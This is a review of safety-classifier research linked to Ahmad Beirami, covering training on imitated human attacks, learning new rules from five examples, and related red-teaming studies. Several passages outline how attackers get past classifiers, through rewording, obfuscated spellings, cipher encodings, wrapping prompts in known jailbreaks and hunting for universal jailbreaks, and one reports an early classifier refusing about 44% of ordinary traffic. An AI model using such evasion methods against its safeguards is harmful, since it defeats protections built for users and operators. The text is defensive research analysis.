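# Ahmad Beirami's Work on Safety Classifiers and the Adversarial Robustness of Language Models

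## Safety classifiers, human attackers and Beirami's part in the research

Ahmad Beirami, a machine-learning researcher formerly of Google Research and Google DeepMind, has co-authored several papers on safety classifiers and the language models those classifiers guard. A safety classifier is a model that labels text as violating or not violating a content rule, such as a ban on threats. The papers concern how well these systems withstand people trying to defeat them. Two papers from October 2023 are about the classifiers. One covers training a classifier on machine-made imitations of human attacks, and the other covers adapting a classifier to a new rule from five examples. Two papers from 2024 are about models that generate text.

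### What a classifier does and how researchers score it

A forum or social network can run a safety classifier on users' posts, to hide the bad ones or send them to a human moderator. A company with a chatbot can run one on users' prompts before the language model answers, and on the model's answers before anyone reads them. In each case, the classifier gives the text a score between 0 and 1, and a high score means the text probably breaks the rule. The operator picks a threshold and treats everything above it as a violation.

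Take an invented case. A classifier for threats scores ten comments. Four really are threats, and they score 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3. The six harmless comments score 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier flags three comments, two of them threats. Its precision (the share of flagged comments that are real violations) is 2/3, and its recall (the share of real violations that it flags) is 2/4. F1 combines the two:

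F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In this example, F1 is 0.57. The other common score, AUC, does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless comment, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The violation scores higher in 22 of the example's 4 × 6 = 24 pairs, so the AUC is 0.92. The classifier therefore ranks the comments well, but the threshold is in the wrong place. Moving it to 0.25 raises F1 to 0.89 without changing AUC.

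Now suppose that someone rewords the 0.9 threat, keeping its meaning, until it scores 0.05.

| | Accuracy | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.5 | 70% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Threshold 0.25 | 90% | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Threshold 0.25, after the rewording | 80% | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The reworded threat is an adversarial example, an input that someone wrote or altered to make the classifier mislabel it. Clean accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on examples that nobody wrote to fool it, such as those in the first two rows.

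Accuracy alone can mislead when violations are rare. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) used comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, about one in ten of which was offensive. A classifier that called every comment safe would be about 90% accurate but catch nothing. The researchers therefore preferred the F1 of the offensive class, reported on a 100-point scale. A simple word-averaging model scored 71.4 on this measure, and a stronger model scored 83.4. On a version of F1 weighted by how common each class is, they scored 94.8 and 96.7, which makes both look nearly perfect.

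### Why unfamiliar text defeats a classifier

A classifier learns whichever features of its training texts correlate with each label, and some of those correlations are accidents of the data. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) collected the known cases for hate speech in *Learning from the Worst*. The word "gay" appears disproportionately in the toxic part of some training sets, so models trained on them flag harmless comments that contain it. Many models treat slurs as hateful even when members of the targeted group have reclaimed them. Classifiers can also miss hateful messages because of a misspelling, digits in place of letters, or a few extra words at the end. An attacker can also evade detection by changing the target to a group that the training data hardly covers. Even without an attacker, classifiers trained on Twitter posts make mistakes on posts from Gab, another social network.

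The obvious remedy is adversarial training, which is further training on adversarial examples with their correct labels. In image recognition, a computer can produce those examples in bulk, because a slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat. This is harder with text, because changing one word can turn a threat into a joke and make the old label wrong. Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, the first of the two classifier papers, argue that this difficulty pushed researchers towards tiny edits, such as swapping in synonyms, that keep the label correct but look little like real attacks. Real attackers make much larger changes and learn from each other's successes. The alternative is to have people write the attacks.

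### The cycle of attack and retraining

The phrase "build it, break it, fix it" comes from computer security, where Ruef and colleagues used it in 2016 for a contest in writing secure programs. In 2017, Ettinger and colleagues applied the building and breaking steps to language processing, with one team making systems and another writing examples that exposed their faults. Dinan and colleagues, at Facebook AI Research, had crowdworkers do the breaking, added a retraining step and repeated the whole sequence. The title of the 2023 imitation paper plays on theirs.

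The researchers started with BERT, a language model from Google, and trained it to detect offensive Wikipedia comments. Crowdworkers then wrote messages that they considered unacceptable in a friendly chat with a stranger but that the classifier labeled safe. Each worker could earn up to five points, with two tries at each. Once the researchers had 1,000 such messages, they retrained the classifier on everything collected so far and opened another attack round. In that round, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the newest one.

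The workers' average score fell from 4.56 out of 5 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. At most a small part of that fall came from having to fool two classifiers at once, since fewer than 1% of messages in the second and third rounds got past the newest classifier but were caught by the original. Dinan and colleagues also compared the language of 100 first-round attacks with that of 100 offensive messages from workers who had no model to fool. The attacks contained no profanity, compared with 13% of the other messages, but used more negation (23% compared with 12%) and more figurative language (19% compared with 11%). One of their examples, "Snakes hiding in the grass", is an insult that contains no offensive words.

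After three rounds, the retrained classifier reached an F1 of 67.6 on attacks held back from training. A classifier trained on an equal number of offensive messages that the workers wrote without trying to beat a model reached 41.8. That comparison is the most useful one in the paper because it separates the value of attacks from the value of having more data. The original classifier's score of 0 on the same test is much less informative, because the collection included only messages that classifier had missed, which guaranteed the score.

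Retraining made the classifier worse on ordinary text. Its F1 on Wikipedia comments fell from 83.3 to 78.0. The drop came entirely from false alarms, since precision fell from 85.3 to 71.4 while recall rose from 81.5 to 86.1.

Attackers still had options after three rounds. When the researchers let workers attack the same hardened classifier with replies inside a conversation, the average score rose back to 2.89. The classifier had learned only from single messages, and a remark like "Yes, you should definitely do it!" seems harmless unless one sees that it answers a question about self-harm.

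Vidgen and colleagues ran the cycle on hate speech, with 20 trained annotators in place of crowdworkers, and collected 41,255 entries over four rounds. They also had annotators make the smallest edit that would turn a hateful entry into a harmless one, or the reverse, so that a model could not rely on giveaway words. Accuracy on HateCheck, a separate suite of test cases, rose from 60% for the first round's model to 95% for the last. But performance dropped substantially when they tested a model on entries from annotators who were absent from its training data. A classifier trained on human attacks evidently learns, in part, the habits of the particular people who wrote them, so Vidgen and colleagues drew about half of each test set from annotators who had not contributed to the training data.

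By 2021 the cycle had become a public platform. In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) described a website where people attack a live model and other people check the results. Hate speech was one of its first four tasks. They acknowledged that annotators may fix on one flaw of one model, and that a model that improves against new attacks may get worse against old ones. They advised testing on every past round and on good fixed test sets, but conceded that nobody can guarantee that attacks on today's models will be informative about later ones.

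### What human attacks cost

Kiela and colleagues put the cost of writing and checking one adversarial example at about $1.00 for a task in which a model judges whether one statement follows from another. Ordinary examples for the same task had cost $0.50 in one dataset and $0.64 in another. The cost adds up because collections run to tens of thousands of examples, and Kiela and colleagues expected the price to rise as models improve, since failed attempts also cost money.

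In 2019, the share of crowdworkers' messages that got past the classifier fell from 74% in the first round to 18% in the third. At those rates, a worker needed an average of about 1.4 messages per success in the first round and 5.6 in the third.

Collecting hate speech takes extra work. In the second round, three to five other annotators checked every original entry that had fooled the model, and an expert reviewed the 760 that were disputed. The annotators also needed long training and some protection from the material, since they had to write abuse and, in later rounds, search real hate sites for inspiration. Vidgen and colleagues kept the team small for these reasons, which is partly why individual writing habits became a problem.

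Kiela and colleagues suggest that tests built from attacks may stay difficult for longer than ordinary ones, which could make them worth the higher price. Sinha and colleagues instead treat the collection of past attacks as fixed and try to get more protection out of it.

### Adapting attackers and new rules

The two 2023 papers address different failures. In the imitation paper, the definition of hate speech stays the same from the first round to the fourth, but attackers change how they phrase it. The classifier's owner has thousands of past attacks and wants protection against the next ones without buying more attacks or switching to a larger model.

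*Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Balashankar, Ma and colleagues, 2023) addresses the case where the rule itself is new. For example, a platform that already detects insults and obscenity decides that it must also detect threats. Training a safety classifier usually takes thousands of examples for each rule, but the platform has only five. It did not choose those five, and they may be a poor sample of what the rule covers, because early examples of a new kind of violation tend to come from user interactions or from red teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model behave unsafely.

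A method that generates new examples from past attacks has very few to work from when the rule is a day old. A classifier that has just learned a rule from five examples also has no special defence against someone who then studies it for gaps. Learning new rules and resisting attackers do overlap in places. Balashankar and colleagues list a new attack pattern, along with a news event and a new slur, among the things that can make a classifier out of date.

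### Beirami's part

Beirami is third of six authors on the imitation paper, whose first two authors, Aradhana Sinha and Ananth Balashankar, contributed equally. He is fourth of seven on the new-rule paper. Alex Beutel, who did the work at Google before moving to OpenAI, is last on both, where machine-learning papers usually list the senior researcher. Five people, including Beirami, are named on both papers, so it makes more sense to read them as a team's work than as one person's. In 2024 Beirami was last of three authors on a paper with Nevan Wichers about automated red teaming, and sixth of eight on one led by Xiangyu Qi about how shallow the safety training of language models can be.

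Beirami does not present the classifier work as his most important. His website's page of selected publications, *Academic Engagements*, lists the paper with Qi but not the other three. The paper with Qi won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

According to his Google Research staff profile, *Ahmad Beirami*, he moved to industry in 2018 from a joint postdoctoral post at Harvard and MIT, and led research at Electronic Arts and then Meta AI before his years at Google. He left Google DeepMind after three years. By 2 September 2025 he was writing about corporate work in the past tense (Beirami, 2025), and The Information Bottleneck's podcast episode of 7 October, *RL with Ahmad Beirami* (2025), introduced him as an ex-researcher at Google. In November 2025 his social media profile gave his current occupation only as "stealth", which usually means an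 unannounced venture.

Outside the papers, there is little evidence of Beirami's own views on safety filters. His website lists the safety and robustness of language models among the areas in which he has led product launches, but the achievements he describes there are in text generation, a digital assistant and game testing. His posts from August to November 2025 are mostly about research practice and peer review. In the post closest to the subject, on 6 September, he complains about researchers who prove a narrow result under many assumptions and then present it as a broad one, but he is discussing provable claims in general.

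## Training on imitated human attacks and testing on later ones

If human attacks are expensive, a classifier's owner could use a model to imitate the ones they already have. Sinha and colleagues tested this idea on datasets in which people had completed several rounds of attacks. They trained a language model to imitate the early attacks, used it to generate many more, and trained a classifier on the real and generated attacks. They then tested the classifier on the later rounds, which represented future attacks and which neither model had seen in training.

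### The rules of the test

The main experiment uses Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a natural language inference dataset rather than a safety one. A model reads a premise and a hypothesis, then decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Attackers write hypotheses that the model will mislabel. In the first round they attacked BERT-Large, the larger version of BERT, and produced 16,946 training examples. In the second and third rounds they attacked RoBERTa, a stronger model based on BERT. The other experiment uses hate speech data from Vidgen and colleagues.

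Sinha and colleagues used BERT-Large as the classifier throughout. They generated the attacks with T5, another Google language model, because it is about as good as BERT-Large. On ordinary inference examples, T5 scores 91% and BERT-Large 89%. If a much stronger model had generated the attacks, the classifier might have improved by picking up task knowledge from that model, and nobody could have told how much the imitation had contributed.

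### Two ways to imitate an attacker

The simpler method is direct imitation (DI). T5 receives a premise and a letter for the intended label, and learns to produce the hypothesis that a human attacker wrote for them. After training, it writes up to 100 new hypotheses for each of the same premises. Hate speech has no premise, so T5 instead receives the first half of a post and writes the rest.

DI does not check whether each new hypothesis T5 generates has the intended label. When the researchers read 100 of them, only 39% had the intended label, and labels assigned at random would be right about a third of the time.

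The second method, imitation plus controlled exploration (ICE), steers the text towards the intended label as T5 writes it:

1. T5 learns two tasks from the human attacks: writing the attacker's hypothesis for a given premise, and predicting the correct label for a premise and hypothesis together.
2. The researchers freeze T5 and train a very small classifier, with a single layer, to predict the label from T5's internal activations (the numbers its layers compute as it processes text).
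3. T5 starts a new hypothesis. Before each word, the small classifier estimates how well the text so far fits the intended label, and ten small updates to T5's weights push the text towards that label. T5 then picks the word.
4. Once the hypothesis is complete, T5 goes back to its saved weights and begins the next one.

The updates in step 3 reduce this quantity:

loss = classifier loss + λ × reconstruction loss

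The classifier loss is high when the text seems to have the wrong label, and the reconstruction loss is high when the text differs from the human attack that T5 started from. A positive λ therefore keeps the new text close to the old attack, while a negative λ pushes it away. Sinha and colleagues set λ to 0 for ANLI and −1.5 for hate speech, so the imitation in ICE comes from the training in step 1, not from the reconstruction loss.

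Steering works only if the small classifier is usually right, but it scores only 71% even on ordinary inference examples, and these attacks fooled a far larger model. The researchers therefore train both T5 and the small classifier on the same attacks that T5 will then imitate, which they call a warm start. The small classifier has seen the correct answers for those attacks, so it can give sensible guidance on text that resembles them.

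T5 mostly mixes its training examples rather than repeating them, because it samples words with some randomness and was trained on several hypotheses for each premise. In one human attack, the writer said that the population of Nassau County had increased from 2010 to 2016, and another attack mentioned the Crystal Mountain Resort. ICE produced "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016." Some other ICE output is closer to nonsense, such as "There are at least several teams in life". Still, 78% of the ICE examples that the researchers checked had the correct label, twice the share for DI.

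### Large gains on inference, from a low start

The table gives percent accuracy on human attacks. Every classifier was first trained on ordinary inference examples. TextFooler and BERT-Attack are existing methods that replace words in the human attacks with near-synonyms.

| Attacks used in training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real round 1 attacks only | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 |
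| Real + TextFooler | 24.1 | 27.9 | 30.3 |
| Real + BERT-Attack | 35.1 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
| Real + DI | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
| Real + ICE | 50.1 | 43.4 | 39.9 |

Guessing among the three possible answers gets about 33% right. The classifier trained only on real attacks did no better than that on the later rounds. ICE raised its accuracy to between 7 and 10 points above guessing, but it still got more than half of the later attacks wrong. The gains are much larger than the standard error over three training runs, which was 2.9 points for ICE on round 2 and below 1.5 for the other DI and ICE results. Whether ICE beats DI is less certain. The abstract reports the better method for each round, which makes little difference here.

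Imitations of the round 1 attacks improved the classifier's round 3 score as much as a second round of human attacks did. When Sinha and colleagues trained the classifier on the real attacks from both of the first two rounds, it scored 38.4% on round 3. Imitations of round 1 alone had brought it to about 40%. The second human round had 45,460 training examples, which would cost about $45,000 at Kiela and colleagues' estimate of a dollar per example. One ICE run took about 100 hours of GPU time. ICE added less once the second round was available, raising the round 3 score by 4.4 points, to 42.8%, compared with 10.5 points with round 1 alone.

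The content of the human attacks evidently matters. When the researchers had DI and ICE imitate ordinary inference examples instead, the classifier scored between 28% and 34% on the later rounds. Training longer on the real attacks worked slightly less well than DI, with best scores of 40.8% and 42.2% respectively on a separate set of round 1 attacks. The researchers did not report this comparison for the later rounds, where the gains were larger.

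The word-substitution methods left the classifier at or below chance on both later rounds and made it much worse on round 1. After training on TextFooler's output, the classifier scored 7% on MNLI, a standard set of ordinary inference examples. That is far below chance, so the classifier had learned something systematically wrong. More careful training on TextFooler data might do less damage.

### Little gain on later hate speech

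For hate speech, Sinha and colleagues imitated attacks from the second round, because the first round's writers had not been trying to fool a model. The scores are AUC, with the standard error over three runs.

| Attacks used in training | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks only | 0.76 ± 0.001 | 0.78 ± 0.003 | 0.77 ± 0.001 |
| Real + TextFooler | 0.78 ± 0.011 | 0.77 ± 0.012 | 0.76 ± 0.009 |
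| Real + BERT-Attack | 0.78 ± 0.013 | 0.76 ± 0.015 | 0.77 ± 0.017 |
| Real + DI | 0.84 ± 0.013 | 0.77 ± 0.034 | 0.76 ± 0.018 |
| Real + ICE | 0.83 ± 0.032 | 0.80 ± 0.024 | 0.79 ± 0.018 |

Both methods clearly helped on the round they imitated. On later rounds, DI did not help, and ICE gained 0.02, which is about the size of its standard error. The abstract pairs DI's 0.84 on the current round with ICE's 0.79 on a future one. This makes the result look only slightly better than it is, since ICE alone reached 0.83 and 0.79. The bigger problem is that three runs are too few to distinguish a gain of 0.02 from luck. Only this one of the two datasets concerns a safety classifier, so the paper's evidence is weakest on the dataset most relevant to safety.

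DI may have failed because half of the hate speech entries are minimal edits that reverse the label of another entry, and DI learned from such pairs. Its output often resembled the wrong member of the pair, so many labels were wrong. For example, it produced a plainly racist sentence when it was supposed to produce a harmless one.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Retraining on real attacks had already lowered accuracy on MNLI from 86% to 77%. Adding generated attacks lowered it further, to 69% with DI and 66% with ICE. On SNLI, another set of ordinary examples, the same two steps lowered accuracy from 90% to 82% and then to about 75%. Compared with training on real attacks alone, adding ICE attacks raised accuracy on later attacks by about 11 points and lowered it on MNLI by about the same amount.

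Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this loss as a risk. It would be serious for most operators, because nearly all of their traffic is ordinary. False alarms can also force a company to weaken its safeguards. Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that Anthropic cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work in areas such as virology.

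### How many human attacks the method needs

Sinha and colleagues write in their introduction that the method works with as few as 500 human attacks, and in their conclusion that it works with 1,000. Their results support the second number better. When they gave the DI generator 500 human attacks, the classifier scored 30.8% on round 2, below the 32.5% it had reached without any generated data. It improved on round 3, from 29.4% to 32.6%, but was still no better than guessing. With 1,024 human attacks, it scored about 36% on both later rounds. On round 1, it stayed below its original 44.1% until the generator had 8,192 attacks.

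In this experiment, only the generator was limited to 1,000 human attacks. The classifier had already trained on all 16,946, so the result does not show that a classifier owner with only 1,000 attacks would benefit.

It is also unclear how much adding more human attacks helps. Each of these runs used 10,000 generated examples, but the best scores, 48.2%, 39.1% and 40.1%, which are listed for the full set of human attacks, also appear elsewhere in the paper for a run with 850,000 generated examples. There, the run with the full set of human attacks and 10,000 generated examples scored 41.8%, 32.3% and 36.3%, no better than the results with 1,024 human attacks. The final jump in scores therefore seems to come from generating more examples.

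### Judging generated attacks in advance

Training a classifier on every candidate set of attacks is slow, so researchers usually judge the attacks before training. They prefer attacks that have correct labels, fool the current classifier and resemble real attacks. Sinha and colleagues argue that none of these qualities predicts whether training on the attacks will help against later human attacks. The second column below counts only correctly labeled attacks, and the current classifier is the one trained on real round 1 attacks.

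| Method | Correct labels | Attacks that fool the classifier | Round 2 accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 51% | 98% | 27.9% |
| DI | 39% | 87% | 39.1% |
| ICE | 78% | 88% | 43.4% |

TextFooler beat DI on both measures but was much less useful. Its attacks were also statistically more similar to the real round 2 attacks than DI's were. These results are a reason not to choose a method by these measures alone, particularly by attack success, because an attack can fool a classifier and still be useless for training it to handle what people write.

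The broader claim, that the measures do not predict usefulness, is based on little data. The label figures come from 100 examples per method, and the gap between TextFooler and DI is less than two standard errors. ICE had by far the most correct labels and also the best round 2 score, which is consistent with the usual advice. The researchers reported no statistically significant correlation between any of the measures and accuracy, but their p-values imply only three data points for label noise and four for attack success. With three points, a correlation has to exceed 0.99 to be significant, so the test had little chance of detecting a relationship.

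One of those p-values also looks like a misprint. The correlation between attack success and accuracy on round 1 was −0.98, with a reported p-value of 0.20, but four data points would give 0.02. If 0.20 is a misprint, one correlation was significant after all, and the sets of attacks that fooled classifiers most often went with the lowest accuracy. That correlation concerns the round that the methods imitated, so it is not evidence of how to prepare for later rounds.

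### Attacks unlike the old ones

The later rounds in these datasets used the same task and the same kind of crowdsourcing as the early ones, so a method that recombines old phrases has a reasonable chance of working on them. New kinds of abuse are harder, as two of the same researchers found with other colleagues a year later. In *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024) examined whether existing methods could generate attacks of a type missing from their starting examples. They thank Beirami for comments, but he is not an author.

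They used online comments with five labeled types of toxicity, such as threats and insults. For each type, they gave several methods 25 comments of other types and counted how many of the results both belonged to the missing type and got past Perspective API, a public toxicity classifier. The best method for each type succeeded between 2% and 5.4% of the time. One language model's output got past the classifier in 35% to 49% of cases, but only 5% to 14% of it was of the missing type.

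These percentages are rough. Each comes from repeated samples of 50 comments, so 5% means two or three comments. Another language model judged each comment's type, and it was right only 76% to 86% of the time. Lal and colleagues list the imitation paper among methods that cannot go beyond the types in their starting data, which fits how ICE works, but they did not run DI or ICE.

Classifiers also have difficulty with unfamiliar attacks. Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, compared 15 models that screen chatbot conversations, using 100 unsafe and 100 safe prompts. Four models from IBM missed at most 2% of the unsafe prompts when these were placed inside one well-known attack. But three of the four also flagged at least 92% of the safe prompts inside the same attack, which suggests that they were reacting to the attack's wording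 and not to the request. After the researchers reworded the attack, the four models missed 29% to 98% of the unsafe prompts. Training on many imitated attacks could cause the same problem unless the training set also contains harmless text in the same style, as the hate speech data does.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten models and found a comparable drop. The model with the best overall accuracy fell from 91.0% on public test prompts to 33.8% on 145 new ones. Young suspects the public prompts had leaked into its training data. The new prompts were also more subtly worded, so their difficulty may explain some of the drop. Another model lost only 6.5 points.

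### Attackers who can respond

Sinha and colleagues tested their retrained classifiers on later rounds of attacks that people had already written to fool other models. The experiment therefore shows that some existing attacks work less often after retraining. Because nobody attacked the retrained classifiers directly, it does not show how long a person would need to find new attacks, which Sinha and colleagues list among its limitations.

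Anthropic has since run the missing kind of test, in which people attack classifiers trained on generated data, although its method is different. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, had strong language models write training examples from a list of permitted and forbidden content, and added machine-made attacks based on known techniques. They then offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that defeats a model's safeguards on most questions in a field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it. None of the 113 reports they submitted described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions, even at half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

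That version was too strict to use because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. An improved version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and blocked over 95% of attacks of kinds absent from its training data, but those attacks were automated.

People later had more success against a system of the same design that refused few requests. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, and four of these worked on every test question. Those four took an average of 27 hours each to find. A redesigned system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts and no universal jailbreak. At the older system's rate, they would have found three or four vulnerabilities in that many attempts, so the redesign is probably an improvement,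 but this is based on very few events. The paid attackers also found no universal jailbreak in an intermediate version, but outside experts with automated tools found several.

These results show that classifiers can learn a lot from generated attacks, that people can take many hours to beat those classifiers, and that a fixed test can miss a lot. They do not show that imitating human attackers is what helps, because Anthropic used much stronger models and changed many things at once.

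Companies still go through the cycle of attack and repair. After a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 led to US export controls, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure covers an attack the company already knew about. Zhang, Xia and colleagues reported in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (2026) that by October, a newer method in which the model assesses its own conversations had revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

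## Learning a new safety rule from five examples

A platform with only five examples of a new safety rule has too few to imitate. Balashankar and colleagues supplement them with the platform's labeled data for older rules. They aim to score higher on the new rule than the existing classifier does without any examples of it.

### Borrowing examples from the old rules

The method is called data-augmented prompt tuning (DAPT). It starts from PaLM, a Google language model with 62 billion parameters, which the researchers had already fine-tuned on the old rules.

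1. For the five new examples, DAPT finds the 100 most similar examples in the old rules' training data.
2. It puts 50 extra vectors in front of the model's input. A language model turns each word of a prompt into a vector, but these vectors do not have to match any real words.
3. It trains only those vectors, for 200 steps, on the 105 examples. Each vector holds 1,024 numbers, so training changes about 50,000 numbers and leaves the model's own weights alone.

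The researchers tried three measures of similarity: shared words, sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning) and similar context around a phrase. Word matching is crude, and its matches for a new example headed "Man's Snoring Threatens to Chase Wife out of Marriage" included one about a man whose personality change when drinking threatens his wife.

The number 100 comes from experience with prompt tuning, which usually needs about that many examples. Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023) had shown in *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone* that prompt tuning could turn PaLM into a safety classifier with a small labeled dataset.

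Pasting the five examples into the prompt would be simpler, but Balashankar and colleagues objected that people usually get this to work by choosing the examples through trial and error, which does not suit a rule whose first examples nobody chose. They also argued against full fine-tuning, because 105 examples are very few for adjusting 62 billion parameters, and ruled out machine-written examples as too expensive for a platform that adds rules often.

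### Withholding one rule at a time

To simulate a new rule, the researchers trained the base model on four rules, gave it five examples of a fifth rule, and tested it on that rule. They repeated this for every rule in two datasets. *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (2025) later used the same design for images, with ten categories that had many images and an eleventh that had only 16.

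The first dataset, Social Chemistry 101, describes everyday situations from online forums. The task is to rate how good or bad an action is on a five-point scale. The five "rules" are moral themes, such as fairness/cheating and sanctity/degradation. The task and scale are the same for every theme, so the withheld theme is closer to an unfamiliar topic than to a new prohibition.

The results for sanctity/degradation separate the effects of DAPT's components. The scores are F1 on a 100-point scale, with the standard error over five random draws of the five examples. The added examples in the table were chosen by shared words, except in the random row.

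| Training for the withheld rule | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 16.5 |
| 5 examples, prompt tuning | 16.8 ± 2.8 |
| 5 examples, full fine-tuning | 18.1 ± 3.1 |
| 5 examples + 100 random old ones, prompt tuning | 19.6 ± 2.5 |
| 5 examples + 100 similar old ones, full fine-tuning | 28.5 ± 1.2 |
| 5 examples + 100 similar old ones, prompt tuning (DAPT) | 38.2 ± 0.9 |

Prompt tuning alone did not help, and neither did adding random examples. Adding similar examples helped with either kind of training, but about twice as much with prompt tuning. Most of the benefit came from the first 100 examples; adding 1,000 raised the score only to 39.3. DAPT still fell well short of a classifier trained on ample data for all five rules, which scored 53.2 across the dataset.

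DAPT performed best on this rule. On care/harm, its score rose only from 31.0 to 38.4, compared with 35.9 for full fine-tuning with the same added examples.

It is unclear why DAPT works so well. The 100 added examples come from the base model's training data, so only the other five contain new information. The base model also scored surprisingly low, at 16.5, when guessing among five answers would score roughly 20. It had already been trained on 60,000 examples of the same question about other themes. DAPT may partly be correcting a base model that had adapted too closely to those themes. If so, a better base model would gain less.

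### Toxic comments and overlapping rules

The second dataset contains Wikipedia comments with five labels. The model receives a comment and a yes-or-no question that names the rule, such as whether the comment is a threat. The scores below are AUC. LoRA, the strongest five-example method on most rules, trains small additions to a model's weights.

| Withheld rule | Base model | LoRA, 5 examples | Best version of DAPT |
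|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Obscene | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Threat | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Insult | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Identity hate | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

On the toxicity dataset, LoRA and ordinary prompt tuning both improved on the base model for every rule, so Balashankar and colleagues are wrong to write that none of the five-example methods did. DAPT still beat the best five-example method by 0.09 to 0.13, the gain the abstract reports. The researchers did not run the control with random added examples on this dataset, so these results cannot show that similarity matters.

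A more serious problem is that the rules overlap. The toxic and obscene labels have a correlation of 0.68, and the researchers acknowledge that such overlap may inflate the gains. They cite the threat label as a counterexample, because its correlation with each of the other labels is at most 0.16 and DAPT still raised its AUC by 0.20.

But the correlation is low mainly because threats are rare. Of the 159,000 comments in the data, about 400 are threats and 15,200 are toxic. With those counts, the correlation would be about 0.16 even if every threat were also labeled toxic. The reported correlation is 0.16, so nearly all threats are probably labeled toxic.

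A classifier that detected toxicity perfectly but could not distinguish threats from other toxic comments would score a threat higher than the 91% of other comments that are not toxic, and the same as the remaining 9%. If the test comments have the same mix as the training data, its AUC on threats would be about 0.95. DAPT's 0.91 is therefore no evidence that it learned to tell threats from insults. Testing whether it could separate threats from other toxic comments would have been much more informative.

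The base model is also a weak baseline here. Its AUC was 0.81 on the toxicity task it was trained for, so DAPT did better on withheld rules with five examples than the base model did on rules it had seen thousands of examples of.

### Unlucky examples and other limits

To simulate unlucky draws, the researchers also picked sets of five examples that were unusually similar to each other, different from each other, near to the old rules, or far from them. Prompt tuning alone depended heavily on which examples were picked. On care/harm, its F1 fell from 31.6 with random examples to 9.0 with the five closest to the old rules, while DAPT's fell from 38.4 to 32.7. The researchers describe DAPT as performing "equally well" with the worst choices, which overstates the result, but DAPT lost at most 5.7 points on any rule, a small drop by comparison.

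DAPT did little harm to performance on the old rules, where F1 was 53.2 before tuning and between 49.9 and 54.1 after. Because the model's weights do not change, an operator could also leave out the 50 vectors when checking the old rules.

These results all come from one model and from English text labeled mostly by white Americans. The paper does not seem to have appeared at a conference or in a journal. Balashankar and colleagues posted one version on 25 October 2023, and dblp's bibliography for Ananth Balashankar, the first author, still listed it only as a preprint in February 2026. The imitation paper came out in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024.

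### Generating variants of a new attack

The paper suggests machine-written examples as future work. A year later, in *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tried them on a related problem, in which the rule stays the same but someone finds a new way around it. They gave the defender one successful attack from each of six known jailbreak strategies. A language model summarized how each attack worked and then wrote similar attacks for other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per strategy. The researchers fine-tuned Llama Guard 2, an open safety classifier from Meta that screens prompts, on these attacks and harmless prompts.

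On average, this cut the success rate of further attacks using the same strategies by 99.6%. It cut the success rate of altered versions, such as a request in Morse code when the defender had seen other ciphers, by 93.6%. Much of the reduction came from the generated variants. Across both kinds of test, about 1.3% of attacks succeeded with the full set of variants, compared with 12% when the researchers instead repeated the one observed attack until the dataset was equally large.

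Refusals of harmless prompts barely rose, but the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same collection, so refusals might rise more on harmless prompts from other sources. As in the imitation study, nobody attacked the retrained classifier directly. Peng and colleagues point out that the approach depends on noticing an attack soon after it first works, and that it is a poor fit where one successful attack could do great damage.

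Machine-written examples may also help when violations are rare. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2025) reports that carefully generating examples with a language model can strengthen the signal from a few positive ones, and that having many negative examples also helps. These probes are small classifiers that use a model's internal activations as input.

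### Writing the rule down

DAPT's tests never gave the model a description of the new rule. The toxicity question contained only the rule's name, and the Social Chemistry question left out even the name. A platform that has just adopted a rule has presumably written it down, and newer classifiers can use that text directly.

OpenAI released two such models, called gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. An operator supplies a policy along with the text to check, and can change the rule by editing the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models for developers who have too few samples to train a good classifier, among other cases. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test that applies several policies at once and counts an answer only if it is right for all of them. The larger model scored 46.3%,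 compared with 32.5% for the general model it was built from and 43.2% for GPT-5 in its thinking mode.

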